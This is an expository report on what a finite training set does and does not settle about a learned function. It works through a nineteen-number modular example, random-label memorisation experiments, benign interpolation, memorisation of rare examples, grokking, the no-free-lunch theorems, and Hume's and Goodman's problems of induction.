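# When is a learned function correct? Judging generalisation from a training set

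## What a training set says, and leaves unsaid, about a function

A *learned function* is the mapping from inputs to outputs that a neural network computes after training. The network is trained on a finite list of examples, then used on inputs that are not in the list. Very many functions agree with any such list but differ on other inputs. So when somebody calls a learned function correct, or its behaviour on new inputs reasonable, the claim depends on what they are comparing it with. People use several standards, which do not always favour the same function.

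Textbooks tend to hedge on whether a learned function must be correct. In *Factors Influencing Generalization*, a chapter of a textbook on neural networks, Reed and Marks (1999) want a system to learn the function underlying its examples, so that it gives "correct (or at least reasonable) outputs" on patterns it has not seen before. Most of what follows is about the qualification "or at least reasonable".

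### How training produces a function

Supervised training starts from examples that pair an input with the desired output. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, use photographs that each show either a car or a bicycle, with a label recording which. The network takes in a photograph as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by adjustable *weights*, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear operation, and the last layer produces the network's output. A *loss function* measures how far the outputs are from the labels, for instance by averaging the squared differences. The training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this step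 many times, commonly on a small batch of examples at a time. After training, the weights no longer change, and the network is a fixed rule that returns an output for any input of the right format, including a photograph that shows neither a car nor a bicycle.

The *training set* is the finite list of input-output pairs given to the learning algorithm. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) use the example of someone who has tasted several papayas and recorded the colour, softness and tastiness of each. The learner must find a rule that predicts the taste of other papayas. They call such a rule a predictor, a hypothesis or a classifier, and the literature uses all three terms for what this report calls a learned function. A function *agrees with the data* if it gives the recorded output for every training input. A rule that predicts "tasty" for a papaya recorded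 as "not tasty" does not agree with the data, however well it does on the rest.

### Three examples and nineteen numbers

Nobody can check a rule for photographs by hand. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, a theoretical paper on why learning from examples works at all, have a case small enough for pencil and paper. The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18, and so are the outputs. The training set has three examples:

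f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8, f(11) = 11.

What is f(0)? Most people will reach for the function f1(x) = x, which simply returns its input and so gives 0. But consider

f2(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19.

"Modulo 19" means that after working out the formula, one adds or subtracts 19 until the result is between 0 and 18. The formula is f1 plus a product of three factors, and the product is zero whenever one of those factors is zero, which happens at 4, 8 and 11.

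| x | x − 4 | x − 8 | x − 11 | product | product modulo 19 | f1(x) | f2(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −4 | −7 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 | −11 | −352 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

In the last row, adding 19 × 19 = 361 to −352 gives 9. So both functions agree with the data, but at x = 0 one returns 0 and the other returns 9.

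Because 19 is prime, a product of three factors is a multiple of 19 only if one of the factors is, and between 0 and 18 that happens only at 4, 8 and 11. The two functions therefore give different answers on the other sixteen inputs, including 0. For inputs from 0 to 18, the outputs of f2 are 9, 0, 8, 1, 4, 4, 7, 0, 8, 18, 17, 11, 6, 8, 4, 0, 2, 16 and 10. They look random next to the orderly outputs of f1, although the formula for f2 fits on one line.

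A neural network could end up computing either function. Bandeira and colleagues prove a theorem that George Cybenko published in 1989: a network with a single layer of hidden units, if it has enough of them, can come as close as one likes to any continuous function on a bounded region. One can join up either list of nineteen outputs into a continuous curve, so nothing in the general form of a network rules out f1 or f2. (Whether training would arrive at f2 is another matter.)

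### The functions that remain in play

Four terms describe the situation after the data are in and before anyone has picked a function.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of functions that a learner can return. For a network of fixed shape, it contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. In the nineteen-number case, a learner might return only rules of the form ax + b, modulo 19. That class contains f1 but not f2.

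The *consistent set*, sometimes called the version space, contains all the functions within a stated class that agree with the training set. Its size depends on the class. Among rules of the form ax + b, two examples are enough to fix a and b, so after three examples f1 is the only member. If the learner may also use squares and cubes, the set has nineteen members, including f1 and f2. With no restriction on the class, Ebtekar and colleagues count about 288 quintillion members.

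The *target function* is the function that, by assumption, produced the labels. Ebtekar and colleagues write it as f\*, and their three examples give three of its values. If f\* is f1, the true answer at 0 is 0. But there may be no such function. If two papayas of the same colour and softness taste different, no rule based only on those two features will be right about both. Reed and Marks allow for this by treating the desired output either as the value of an unknown target function or as a random draw from a joint distribution of inputs and outputs.

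Even where a target function exists, it may lie outside the hypothesis class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats the assumption that the class contains a perfect member as a clean mathematical starting point, but hardly a literal description of the world. More commonly, the class contains no exactly correct function, and the learner has to settle for a good approximation. For example, if the target is f2, a learner limited to ax + b can match at most a few of the values.

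Finally, *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner choose one function over others that fit the data equally well. The idea goes back at least to Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined a bias as any basis for preferring one generalisation to another, other than strict consistency with the examples. Gordon and desJardins quote this definition in a survey of the subject, but use the word more widely, for anything that influences which hypotheses a learner can state or which one it chooses. In the nineteen-number case, a learner that tries formulas in order of degree, starting with constants and then straight lines, will stop at f1. One that considers only formulas beginning x³ − 4x² will return f2 from the same three examples. Both functions fit those examples. The word "bias" is not a criticism here, since a learner needs some way to choose between them.

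### Counting errors, on the list and off it

The *training error* of a function is the share of training examples that it gets wrong. The constant function that returns 4 for every input gives the correct value for f(4) but not for f(8) or f(11), so its training error is two thirds. The functions f1 and f2 have zero training error.

Talking about errors on other inputs in the same way requires an assumption about where those inputs come from. The standard assumption is that the examples are *i.i.d.* (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same unchanging distribution. For example, suppose somebody repeatedly spins a fair wheel numbered 0 to 18 and records each number with the target function's output for it. These examples are i.i.d. because no spin affects a later one and the wheel stays the same. Three consecutive frames from a video of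 the same bicycle would not be independent, since anyone who has seen one frame can more or less predict the next. Zhao describes the assumption as an idealisation that lets theorists distinguish the sample they have from the population they care about. They can use it without believing that real data are i.i.d.

Given such a distribution, the *true risk* of a function f is the probability that it errs on a fresh example (x, y), written P[f(x) ≠ y]. Bandeira and colleagues define it more generally as the expected value of a chosen loss, which equals this probability when the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the wheel is fair and f1 is the target, f1 has a true risk of zero, while f2 errs on sixteen of the nineteen numbers and has a true risk of 16/19, or about 84%. If f2 is the target, the two risks are swapped.

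The *generalisation gap* is the difference between true risk and training error. With f1 as the target, f2 has a gap of 16/19 − 0, so its perfect record on the training set is a very poor guide to its performance on the wheel. Nobody can compute the gap exactly when the distribution is unknown, as it almost always is. Practitioners instead hold back part of their labelled data, a *test set*, and count the errors there after training. As a common starting point, Bandeira and colleagues suggest using 70% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for a final test to run exactly once. They also warn that the test error is only an estimate of the true risk, and that confusing the two can hide noise in the test set, repeated use of the same test data, and changes in the distribution.

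How informative a held-out example is depends on its input. If someone had trained on 4 and 8 and held out 11 for the test, both f1 and f2 would have passed.

An input is *out of distribution* if it comes from a different distribution than the training inputs did. Photographs taken at night are out of distribution for a network trained only on street scenes in daylight. In the nineteen-number case, suppose the wheel carries only 4, 8 and 11. Then f2 has a true risk of zero even when f1 is the target, because no spin can land where the two functions differ. The input 0 is out of distribution for this wheel, so the true risk of zero doesn't help determine f(0).

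### Three questions inside one word

With this vocabulary it is possible to take the word "correct" apart. Someone who asks whether a learned function is correct may be asking any of these:

1. Does the function match the examples?
2. Is it right on other inputs?
3. By what standard does anyone decide what "right" is where no example exists?

Anyone who has the training set can check whether a function matches the examples by running it on each input and comparing its output with the one given. This check requires no opinion about the target function. The table above shows the results for f1 and f2, both of which match.

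Being right on other inputs is different, since it presupposes a correct answer to compare with. If the target is f1, then f2 is wrong to return 9 at x = 0, but if the target is f2, then f1 is wrong there. Ebtekar and colleagues insist that there is no formal difference between the two cases once readers set aside their own preference for f1. The true risk also presupposes correct answers, because it measures how often a function departs from the correct output y, which is already part of its definition.

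Where those answers come from depends on the problem. An untasted papaya has a taste, so one can settle a dispute about it by biting, even though the training set lacks that example. A photograph of a pedal-driven vehicle with four wheels and a closed body is less clear. People could label it, but the label would partly reflect a decision about how to use the words "car" and "bicycle". The nineteen-number case, taken as it stands, consists only of three pairs of numbers and a question about a fourth, with nothing else to examine. If 0 is the correct answer at x = 0, something other than the three pairs has to make it so. A test set would not change this, because whoever wrote its labels would have had to know or decide what they should be.

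"The network has learned the function" can mean that it reproduces the training set, that it does well on a test, or that it has found the one function everybody had in mind. A speaker can easily shift from one meaning to another without noticing which one the evidence supports.

A learned function can be judged by several standards. The least demanding is agreement with the data. In statistical learning theory, the standard is a low probability of error on fresh examples from the same source. *Exact learning* requires the right output on every input. This is stricter because, as Zhao observes, a function can be accurate on average and still behave badly in regions of negligible probability. In another tradition, the correct function is the simplest one that fits. One can also treat what neural networks tend to learn from such data as the normal or expected generalisation, or use the conclusion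 a person draws from the same examples. The last candidate is the *intended function*, the one the designers wanted, whether or not the training set singles it out. Whoever wrote down the three pairs may have meant f1, f2, or some function whose formula nobody has written out.

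## Agreement with the training data as a standard of correctness

A learned function is correct by the least demanding standard if its training error is zero. But a function could meet this standard just by copying the training data.

### A table that copies the answers

A *lookup table* stores the training pairs. It returns the stored output for a training input and a fixed default for anything else. Given f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, a table with the default 0 agrees with the data perfectly. If the target is f1(x) = x and a fair wheel picks the inputs, the table is right on those three numbers and, by luck, on 0, so its true risk is 15/19, or about 79%. If the target is f2, the table does slightly better because f2 happens to return 0 at 1, 7 and 15, but this hardly means the table has learned anything about f2.

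A neural network can do the same job. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any outputs whatsoever on n different inputs of d numbers each. Their construction reduces each input to a single number, sorts the inputs by that number, and gives each one a hidden unit that stays at zero until just before it. For the three examples, units that switch on at 3, 7 and 10 will do:

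c(x) = 4·max(x − 3, 0) − 12·max(x − 7, 0) + 27·max(x − 10, 0).

At x = 4 only the first unit is on, and it gives the required 4. At x = 8 that unit gives 20, so the second must subtract 12 to reach 8. At x = 11 the first two together give 32 − 48 = −16, so the third must add 27 to reach 11. Each new weight corrects the error left by the earlier ones, so the method works for any outputs. The finished function agrees with all three examples, and it also returns 16 at x = 7 and 144 at x = 18.

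The recipe needs few weights. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images, which Zhang and colleagues crop to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours. By their formula, about 102,000 weights are enough to reproduce any labelling of those images. The networks they trained on the images had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights.

### Training on random labels

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might never find them. Training may reach only a much smaller and better-behaved set of functions than the network can represent. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training networks on data whose labels had no relation to the inputs.

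"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" reports experiments on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. Standard image classifiers were trained first on the original labels, then again with every label replaced by a class picked at random, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane". The images, the networks and the training settings stayed the same. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

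| Network and dataset | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

The networks trained on random labels did no better on the test images than blind guessing, which gets 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Yet they fit their training sets almost as well as the networks trained on the true labels, and took only a small constant factor longer to train. The networks on CIFAR-10 also fit images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, training error stayed at zero, while test error rose steadily with the share of random labels to 90%.

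With random labels there is no right answer for an unseen image, and copying the list is all that anyone could do, so it would be unfair to say that the network made a mistake. The experiment matters because it limits what an observer can infer from a perfect training score. In an updated version, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), Zhang and colleagues point out that a quantity with the same value on natural and randomised data can't be a measure of generalisation. Agreement with the training data is such a quantity, since it is about 100% on both. Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that we could learn "nothing at all" from training performance about performance on new examples.

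*Regularisers*, techniques meant to stop a network from fitting accidents in the data, help, but they don't explain why a network trained on real labels does well on new images. Zhang and colleagues switched three of them on and off: data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and dropout (disabling random units during training). On CIFAR-10, turning off random cropping and weight decay lowered Inception's test accuracy from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, turning off all three regularisers lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still about six hundred times the rate of random guessing. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still fit 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels, although AlexNet failed to fit random labels with weight decay on. In much of the later work, researchers look for the explanation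 of generalisation in the bias of gradient descent itself.

### When the labels are wrong

A function can also be as good as possible and still fail the standard. Suppose somebody labels 10,000 different photographs of cars and bicycles and, at random, gives the wrong label one time in ten, so the noise rate q is 0.1. A function that tells every car from every bicycle will disagree with about 1,000 of these labels, so its training error is about 0.1. If fresh examples come from the same labeller, its true risk is also 0.1, and its generalisation gap is close to zero. No function can have a lower true risk, because the labeller's mistakes can't be predicted from the photographs.

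Now take a function that fits all 10,000 labels. Its training error is zero, but its true risk can't be below 0.1, because no function's is. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, a philosophical paper on why networks generalise, give the argument in a line:

true risk − training error = true risk − 0 ≥ q.

The lower bound on the gap between training and test error does not depend on the size of the sample. With ten million photographs the gap would still be at least 0.1, so no theorem that guarantees a small gap for large samples, such as the uniform convergence results of statistical learning theory, can apply to a function that fits every noisy label.

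How bad the fitting function is depends on how it classifies new photographs. Suppose it misclassifies a share e of them. The label differs from its answer on a tenth of the photographs it classifies correctly and on nine tenths of those it misclassifies, so its true risk is 0.1(1 − e) + 0.9e, or 0.1 + 0.8e. With e = 0.05 that is 0.14. With e close to zero, the function is nearly as good as any function can be, even though it reproduces a thousand mistakes. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this *benign interpolation*, and it is common enough in practice that a perfect fit to noisy data is not proof of failure either. But agreement with the training data is an odd standard of correctness if the perfect classifier fails it and a function that can at best equal that classifier passes.

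No function can agree with all the training data if the same input appears with two different labels, as when two papayas look alike but taste different. For example, if we add f(4) = 7 to the three examples above, the consistent set is empty whatever the hypothesis class, so every function is incorrect by the standard of agreement.

Asking instead for as few disagreements as possible works well when inputs repeat, but not when each input appears only once. Suppose we spin the nineteen-number wheel 1,900 times, with f1 as the target and a tenth of the recorded outputs wrong. Each number comes up about a hundred times, with about ninety correct outputs. The function with the fewest disagreements gives the majority output for each number, so it will almost certainly be f1. In a set of 10,000 different photographs, however, no photograph has a majority output. The fewest possible disagreements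 is then zero, which a function achieves by reproducing every wrong output in the training data.

### Memorising rare cases

It would seem to follow that a learner should leave odd-looking examples alone. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that this is often bad advice, and starts from an exact definition of memorising. Train many networks on the full training set S, and many more on S without example i. Then

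mem(i) = P[right on example i after training on S] − P[right on example i after training on S without i].

If 95% of the networks trained with a photograph give it its recorded label, and 20% of those trained without it do, the difference, 0.75, is the photograph's memorisation value. A high value means that the rest of the data was not enough to predict the label.

Feldman's argument concerns data with a *long tail*, in which a few kinds of input are common and many are rare. Photographs of birds, for example, vary in species, angle and lighting, and some combinations will occur only once in a set of n examples. If such an example comes from a kind that makes up roughly 1/n of all inputs, others of that kind are likely enough to appear later that its label is worth memorising. If the example is an outlier, memorising its label has almost no benefit. A learner cannot distinguish these cases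 from a single example, so it must memorise the outliers too in order to benefit from the useful examples.

To estimate roughly how much a learner's error rises if it does not fit examples that are the only one of their kind, Feldman considers 50,000 kinds of input, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i, and a training set of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only one of their kind. With ten equally common classes, the best achievable error rate is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher. Even a mislabelled example is worth fitting if it is the only one of its kind and its recorded label is still the most likely guess. But if a photograph of an ordinary car is mislabelled, the learner can infer the right label from thousands of similar photographs, and memorising the wrong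 one can do harm.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested this theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Computing memorisation values directly would have taken millions of training runs, so they estimated the values by training a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and comparing the networks trained on a given example with those trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had memorisation values of 0.3 or more. Removing these examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing equally many random examples lowered it by about 2.6. So the memorised examples contributed more to test accuracy than random ones did, although they included outliers and labelling mistakes.

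They also looked for individual training images that helped with individual test images. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes, they found 1,015 such pairs. When they removed the training images in these pairs, accuracy on the matching test images dropped from 72.14% to 45.38%. Those test images accounted for nearly all of the overall loss of 2.54 points, as one would expect if each memorised example mostly helps with its own rare kind. But some of the effect comes from near-duplicates and photographs from the same session, which are common in CIFAR-100 and made up almost all of the strongest pairs. More than 80% of the influences were weaker, and in those pairs the images usually looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs.

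Later work has extended the idea to language tasks, and *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a network handle new combinations of them. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising may hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies beyond its own settings to more typical datasets. Feldman judges memorisation by the error rate on fresh examples, so on his argument fitting the training set is good when and because it lowers that error. This gives a reason to want agreement with the training data without making agreement the test of correctness.

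### Grokking

All these cases compare functions after training has finished, but a single network's accuracy on other inputs can also improve during training while it agrees perfectly with its training set. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small tables of arithmetic-like operations and found that test accuracy rose from chance to perfect, sometimes long after the network had fit its training examples.

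The usual task is to add two numbers modulo a prime p. With p = 97 there are 9,409 possible pairs. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains on 1,882 of them and tests on the other 7,527, so accuracy on unseen pairs is measured exactly rather than estimated from a sample. A lookup table that stores the training pairs and gives the same answer for every other pair would get all the training pairs right and about one in 97 of the rest.

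*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) gives timings for a smaller case, with p = 17 and 158 of the 289 pairs in the training set. Training accuracy reached 100% after about 400 steps. Test accuracy passed 50% only at about step 7,000 and 90% at about step 10,500, roughly 26 times as many steps as training accuracy took to reach 100%, and it ended between 96% and 99%. For the roughly ten thousand steps in between, training accuracy did not reflect this improvement. These figures come from a single run, which started from unusually large weights so that the network would memorise the training set first.

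Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed small transformers, networks of the type used in language models, that had learned modular addition. They found that the networks had turned addition into rotation around a circle. In addition modulo 17, for example, the seventeen numbers can be placed at equal distances on a circle, about 21.2 degrees apart. Adding 9 and 12 then means turning by nine steps (190.6 degrees) and by another twelve (254.1 degrees). The total of 444.7 degrees is one full turn plus 84.7 degrees, which is the position of 4, the remainder when 21 is divided by 17.

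A network can work this out by multiplying and adding, because of a trigonometric identity:

cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v.

Here u and v are the angles of the two inputs. A matching identity gives the sine. One can choose an answer by scoring each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The right answer, 4, scores 1. On the circle just described, its neighbour, 5, scores 0.93, which is only slightly less. But on a circle where consecutive numbers are five of those steps apart, 4 still scores 1 and 5 scores −0.27. Adding up the scores from several circles makes the right answer stand out. The different step sizes are the frequencies of a discrete Fourier transform, and Nanda and colleagues describe the networks' algorithm in those terms.

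Someone who knows the finished circuit can look for it in earlier saved copies of the network. They can remove everything from the output except the circuit's frequencies and measure how well the rest performs the task, or remove only those frequencies and measure how much the fit to the training set worsens. Nanda and colleagues call quantities that change smoothly beneath an apparently sudden improvement *progress measures*. They use theirs to divide training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. The circuit grows gradually while test accuracy is still flat. Test accuracy rises sharply as the network shifts from its memorised answers to the completed circuit, and the components that memorised them then disappear.

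So evidence appeared inside the network before it appeared in the network's answers. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Someone watching the run at step 5,000, without knowing that a circle would form, would not have known what to measure. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to do without that prior knowledge of the circuit for two-layer networks.

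The review reports an explanation by Varma and colleagues (2023) for why a network would replace a memorised solution that already fits the training data. If the general circuit can produce the same outputs with smaller weights than the memorised answers need, weight decay, which penalises large weights, keeps favouring it after the training error has reached zero. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* likewise finds that the Fourier structure forms only once weight decay passes a threshold.

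Work in 2026 has made the delay look less fundamental. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the delay's length to how much larger the weights are in the memorising solution than in the general one. All of its twenty runs on modular multiplication grokked, but with p = 97 they took about 3.5 times as long as addition, consistent with the larger weights of their memorising solutions. On sparse parity there was no delay, and test accuracy rose together with training accuracy. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) shortened or removed the delay in modular arithmetic by building some of the symmetry of addition into the network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* reports that training on more of the pairs also removes the delay. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already found grokking without a transformer, in linear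 regression.

These results do not contradict Nanda's circuit analysis, but they suggest that a long plateau results from particular choices about data, weights and architecture rather than being a necessary stage of learning. Whether a network with a perfect training score will eventually find the rule if left running depends on those choices, and with random labels there is no rule to find.

### What agreement does establish

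If the recorded outputs are right, a single disagreement shows that a function is not the target. There are 19¹⁹ functions from the numbers 0 to 18 to themselves, and each correct example on a new input rules out 18 of every 19 remaining functions. If the training set covered all 19 inputs, only one function would remain, and agreeing with the data would mean being correct on every input. The same is true for a network trained on all 9,409 sums modulo 97.

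If some of the outputs in the training data may be wrong, a disagreement shows only that either the function or the recorded output is mistaken, and someone has to look at the photograph to find out which. Nobody disputes the three examples in the nineteen-number case, but 288 quintillion functions agree with them, including the lookup table, f1 and f2.

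## Why the data alone cannot choose between functions

With 288 quintillion functions still in play, one might hope that most of them agree about f(0), or that a cleverer use of the three examples would single one out. A short argument rules out both. It has three premises:

1. A training set records outputs for some inputs and leaves the others blank.
2. For any blank input, and any output one cares to name, some function agrees with the training set and gives that output.
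3. A standard that uses nothing except the training set must treat two functions alike if they match it equally well.

So no such standard can make one output correct at a blank input and another incorrect.

Making the standard a definite rule does not solve this problem, because the three pairs don't determine which rule to apply. Taking the formula of lowest degree gives f1, and taking one that begins x³ − 4x² gives f2. Either result depends on the rule as well as the data.

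### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the training set covers m of the inputs, with m smaller than n. A function that fits has no freedom on those m inputs. On each of the other n − m it can take any of the k outputs, whatever it does elsewhere, so the number of fitting functions is

k × k × … × k = kⁿ⁻ᵐ.

If we fix the output at one blank input, n − m − 1 free choices remain, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of the fitting functions give that output. This number is the same for every possible output.

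Ebtekar and colleagues apply this count to their nineteen numbers. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit, 19¹⁵ (about 15 quintillion) return 0 at x = 0. The same number return 9, and the same number return each of the other seventeen outputs. With more data, fewer functions would fit, but they would still be split evenly among the possible outputs at any unseen input. After eighteen examples, only nineteen functions remain, one for each possible output at the last input.

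When there are infinitely many possible inputs, we can't count the functions that fit the training set, but there is still more than one. Changing any fitting function's value at a single input outside the training set produces another function that fits.

### From functions to learning methods

The count also limits what one can prove about methods of learning. Suppose that, after the three examples, method A predicts a(x) at each blank input x and method B predicts b(x). In any target that fits the examples, we can change the value at each blank input from a(x) to b(x), or from b(x) to a(x), and leave any other value as it is. The new target still fits the examples, but A and B have exchanged scores. Repeating the swap restores the original target, so the targets on which A wins pair off exactly with those on which B wins. A and B tie on any target that the swap leaves unchanged.

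Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a much more general version, and it belongs to a family of results now known as the *no-free-lunch theorems*. Loosely, for any two learning algorithms there are "as many" targets on which A has the lower expected error off the training set as targets on which B does. (The result holds for loss functions like the simple count of right and wrong answers, though not for every loss function.)

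His best-known example concerns *cross-validation*, which holds back part of the training set, fits several candidate methods to the rest, and picks the one that does best on the part held back. Anti-cross-validation picks the one that does worst. Suppose the candidates are "repeat the input" and "always answer 4". They tie on the example f(4) = 4, and repeating the input does better on the other two, so cross-validation chooses it and anti-cross-validation chooses the constant. If the target is f1, the constant is a terrible choice. But applying the swap to f1 gives a target that returns 8 at 8, 11 at 11 and 4 everywhere else. On that target, the constant is right at all sixteen blank inputs and repeating the input is right at none.

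Wolpert (2020) claims in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that our confidence in cross-validation must correspond to some assumption about which targets are likely, and that nobody has managed to write this assumption down. He is not recommending anti-cross-validation, which nobody would use. In an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, he drew the same conclusion about trusting a function because it agrees with the data. Anyone who fits a function, such as a neural network, to a training set and then trusts it on other inputs is relying on an assumption about the physical universe.

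### Starting without a preference

A learner with no initial preference among the functions cannot use the examples to predict values at unseen inputs. Such a learner gives each of the 19¹⁹ functions the same weight (a *uniform prior*). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising these weights, removes every function that contradicts an example and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. After three examples, the remaining 19¹⁶ functions therefore still have equal weights. The probability that f(0) = 0 is then 19¹⁵ divided by 19¹⁶, or 1/19, the same as before the learner saw any examples. The same calculation applies to every possible value at each of the sixteen unseen inputs.

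Suppose instead that a learner starts with half the weight on f1 and spreads the other half evenly over all the functions. Three examples eliminate all but one in 19³, or 6,859, of the evenly spread functions. The odds on f1 against everything else are then 6,859 to 1, so the learner is almost certain that f(0) = 0. This preference for f(0) = 0 comes from the starting weights, because a learner who had started with half the weight on f2 would be equally certain, from the same three examples, that f(0) = 9.

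Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who draws a random function that fits the training data, tests it on held-out examples, and repeats this until one passes. Suppose the target is f1 and the held-out inputs are 0 and 1. Each draw passes with probability 1/361, so after a few hundred draws the statistician will probably have a function that is right on all five known inputs. At each of the other fourteen inputs, it is still right with probability only 1/19, because this filtering uses the held-out examples only as two more training examples.

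Held-out tests work much better than this in practice because people don't test random functions. If the only candidates are f1 and f2, one test at x = 0 shows which is correct on all the remaining inputs. But whoever chose those two had already discarded 288 quintillion other functions without using the test.

### Learning a preference from past problems

A natural reply is that people get their preferences from experience, and that this experience counts as evidence. Formulas like f1 have been right many times, and formulas like f2 hardly ever.

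Suppose a learner has met 100 problems on the numbers 0 to 18, has seen all nineteen values in each, and found that the answer was f1 every time. It now faces the 101st. Ebtekar and colleagues deal with this case by numbering every possible function. The history of problems is then itself a function, which maps each problem's position in the series to the number of its right answer. The learner has seen this larger function at 100 inputs and wants its value at the next. As before, each of the 19¹⁹ functions is the next answer in equally many of the possible continuations. To expect f1 again, the learner must already prefer continuations that follow the same pattern, and deriving that preference from the series would be circular.

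A toy model of evolution shows why the data alone cannot choose between functions. In an infinite population, each creature is born with a fixed function that maps every whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day brings one input x, and only the creatures that return x survive. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. By the evening of the third day, every survivor returns these three inputs unchanged, but the survivors may still differ on the other 16, so their survival doesn't show that the population has adapted to inputs it hasn't yet met.

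Whether selection improves the population's chances depends on which functions were common at the start. If all functions were equally common, one creature in nineteen survives each day, including the fourth, when the input is 0. Selection has then removed nearly all the creatures without improving the survivors' chances. If instead one creature in a thousand had been born with f1 and the rest were evenly mixed, about 87% of the survivors after three days compute f1, and about 88% of the remaining population survives the fourth day. Had the environment rewarded f2, this same population would have survived the first three days equally well, but fewer than 1% of those remaining would have survived the fourth.

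Real evolution did not start from an even mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that functions computed by simple circuits were probably more common from the beginning, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines. They also defend a general preference for short computer programs, known as Solomonoff induction. This preference would provide a starting mixture, but it does not come from the data.

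Using a procedure to choose the preference between functions does not help either. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) makes this point about statisticians who would like a formal test of whether their framework suits a problem. Somebody would still have to choose what the test checks and what counts as adequate.

### Hume and the bread

Philosophers made this argument long before learning algorithms existed. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume argued that people have no grounds for conclusions about objects outside their experience, however often they have seen two things occur together. *Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, opens with Hume's statement and turns immediately to the no-free-lunch theorem.

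In the later *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume argues that the fact that bread has nourished us before doesn't show that the next loaf will. Logic alone can't show this, since there is no contradiction in a loaf that looks the same and fails to nourish. Experience can't show it either. The future has resembled the past so far, but using that to predict that bread will go on nourishing us assumes that the resemblance will continue, which is what we were trying to show.

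Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, compare the theorems to the part of Hume's argument about logic. For any learning method, one can describe without contradiction a situation in which it does badly. They think the novelty and force of Hume's argument lie in the part about experience, which a count of functions on a single problem leaves out. The result about past problems matches that part more closely. Hume's argument also doesn't require a finite list of inputs or equal weights. He thought people still expect the next loaf to nourish them because of custom, which explains the expectation without justifying it.

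### Goodman's grue

Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954) that assuming the future will resemble the past settles less than it seems to. He defined a new colour word, *grue*. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then.

Every emerald examined so far has been green. Every one of them has therefore been grue as well. The two generalisations, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", make these predictions:

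| | Examined before 2030 | Not examined before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | green | green |
| All emeralds are grue | green | blue |

Examining emeralds today cannot show which of the two functions is correct, because both predict green for every one. Holding back a thousand emeralds for a test would not help, for the same reason. The emeralds on which the functions disagree are out of distribution with respect to the date of examination.

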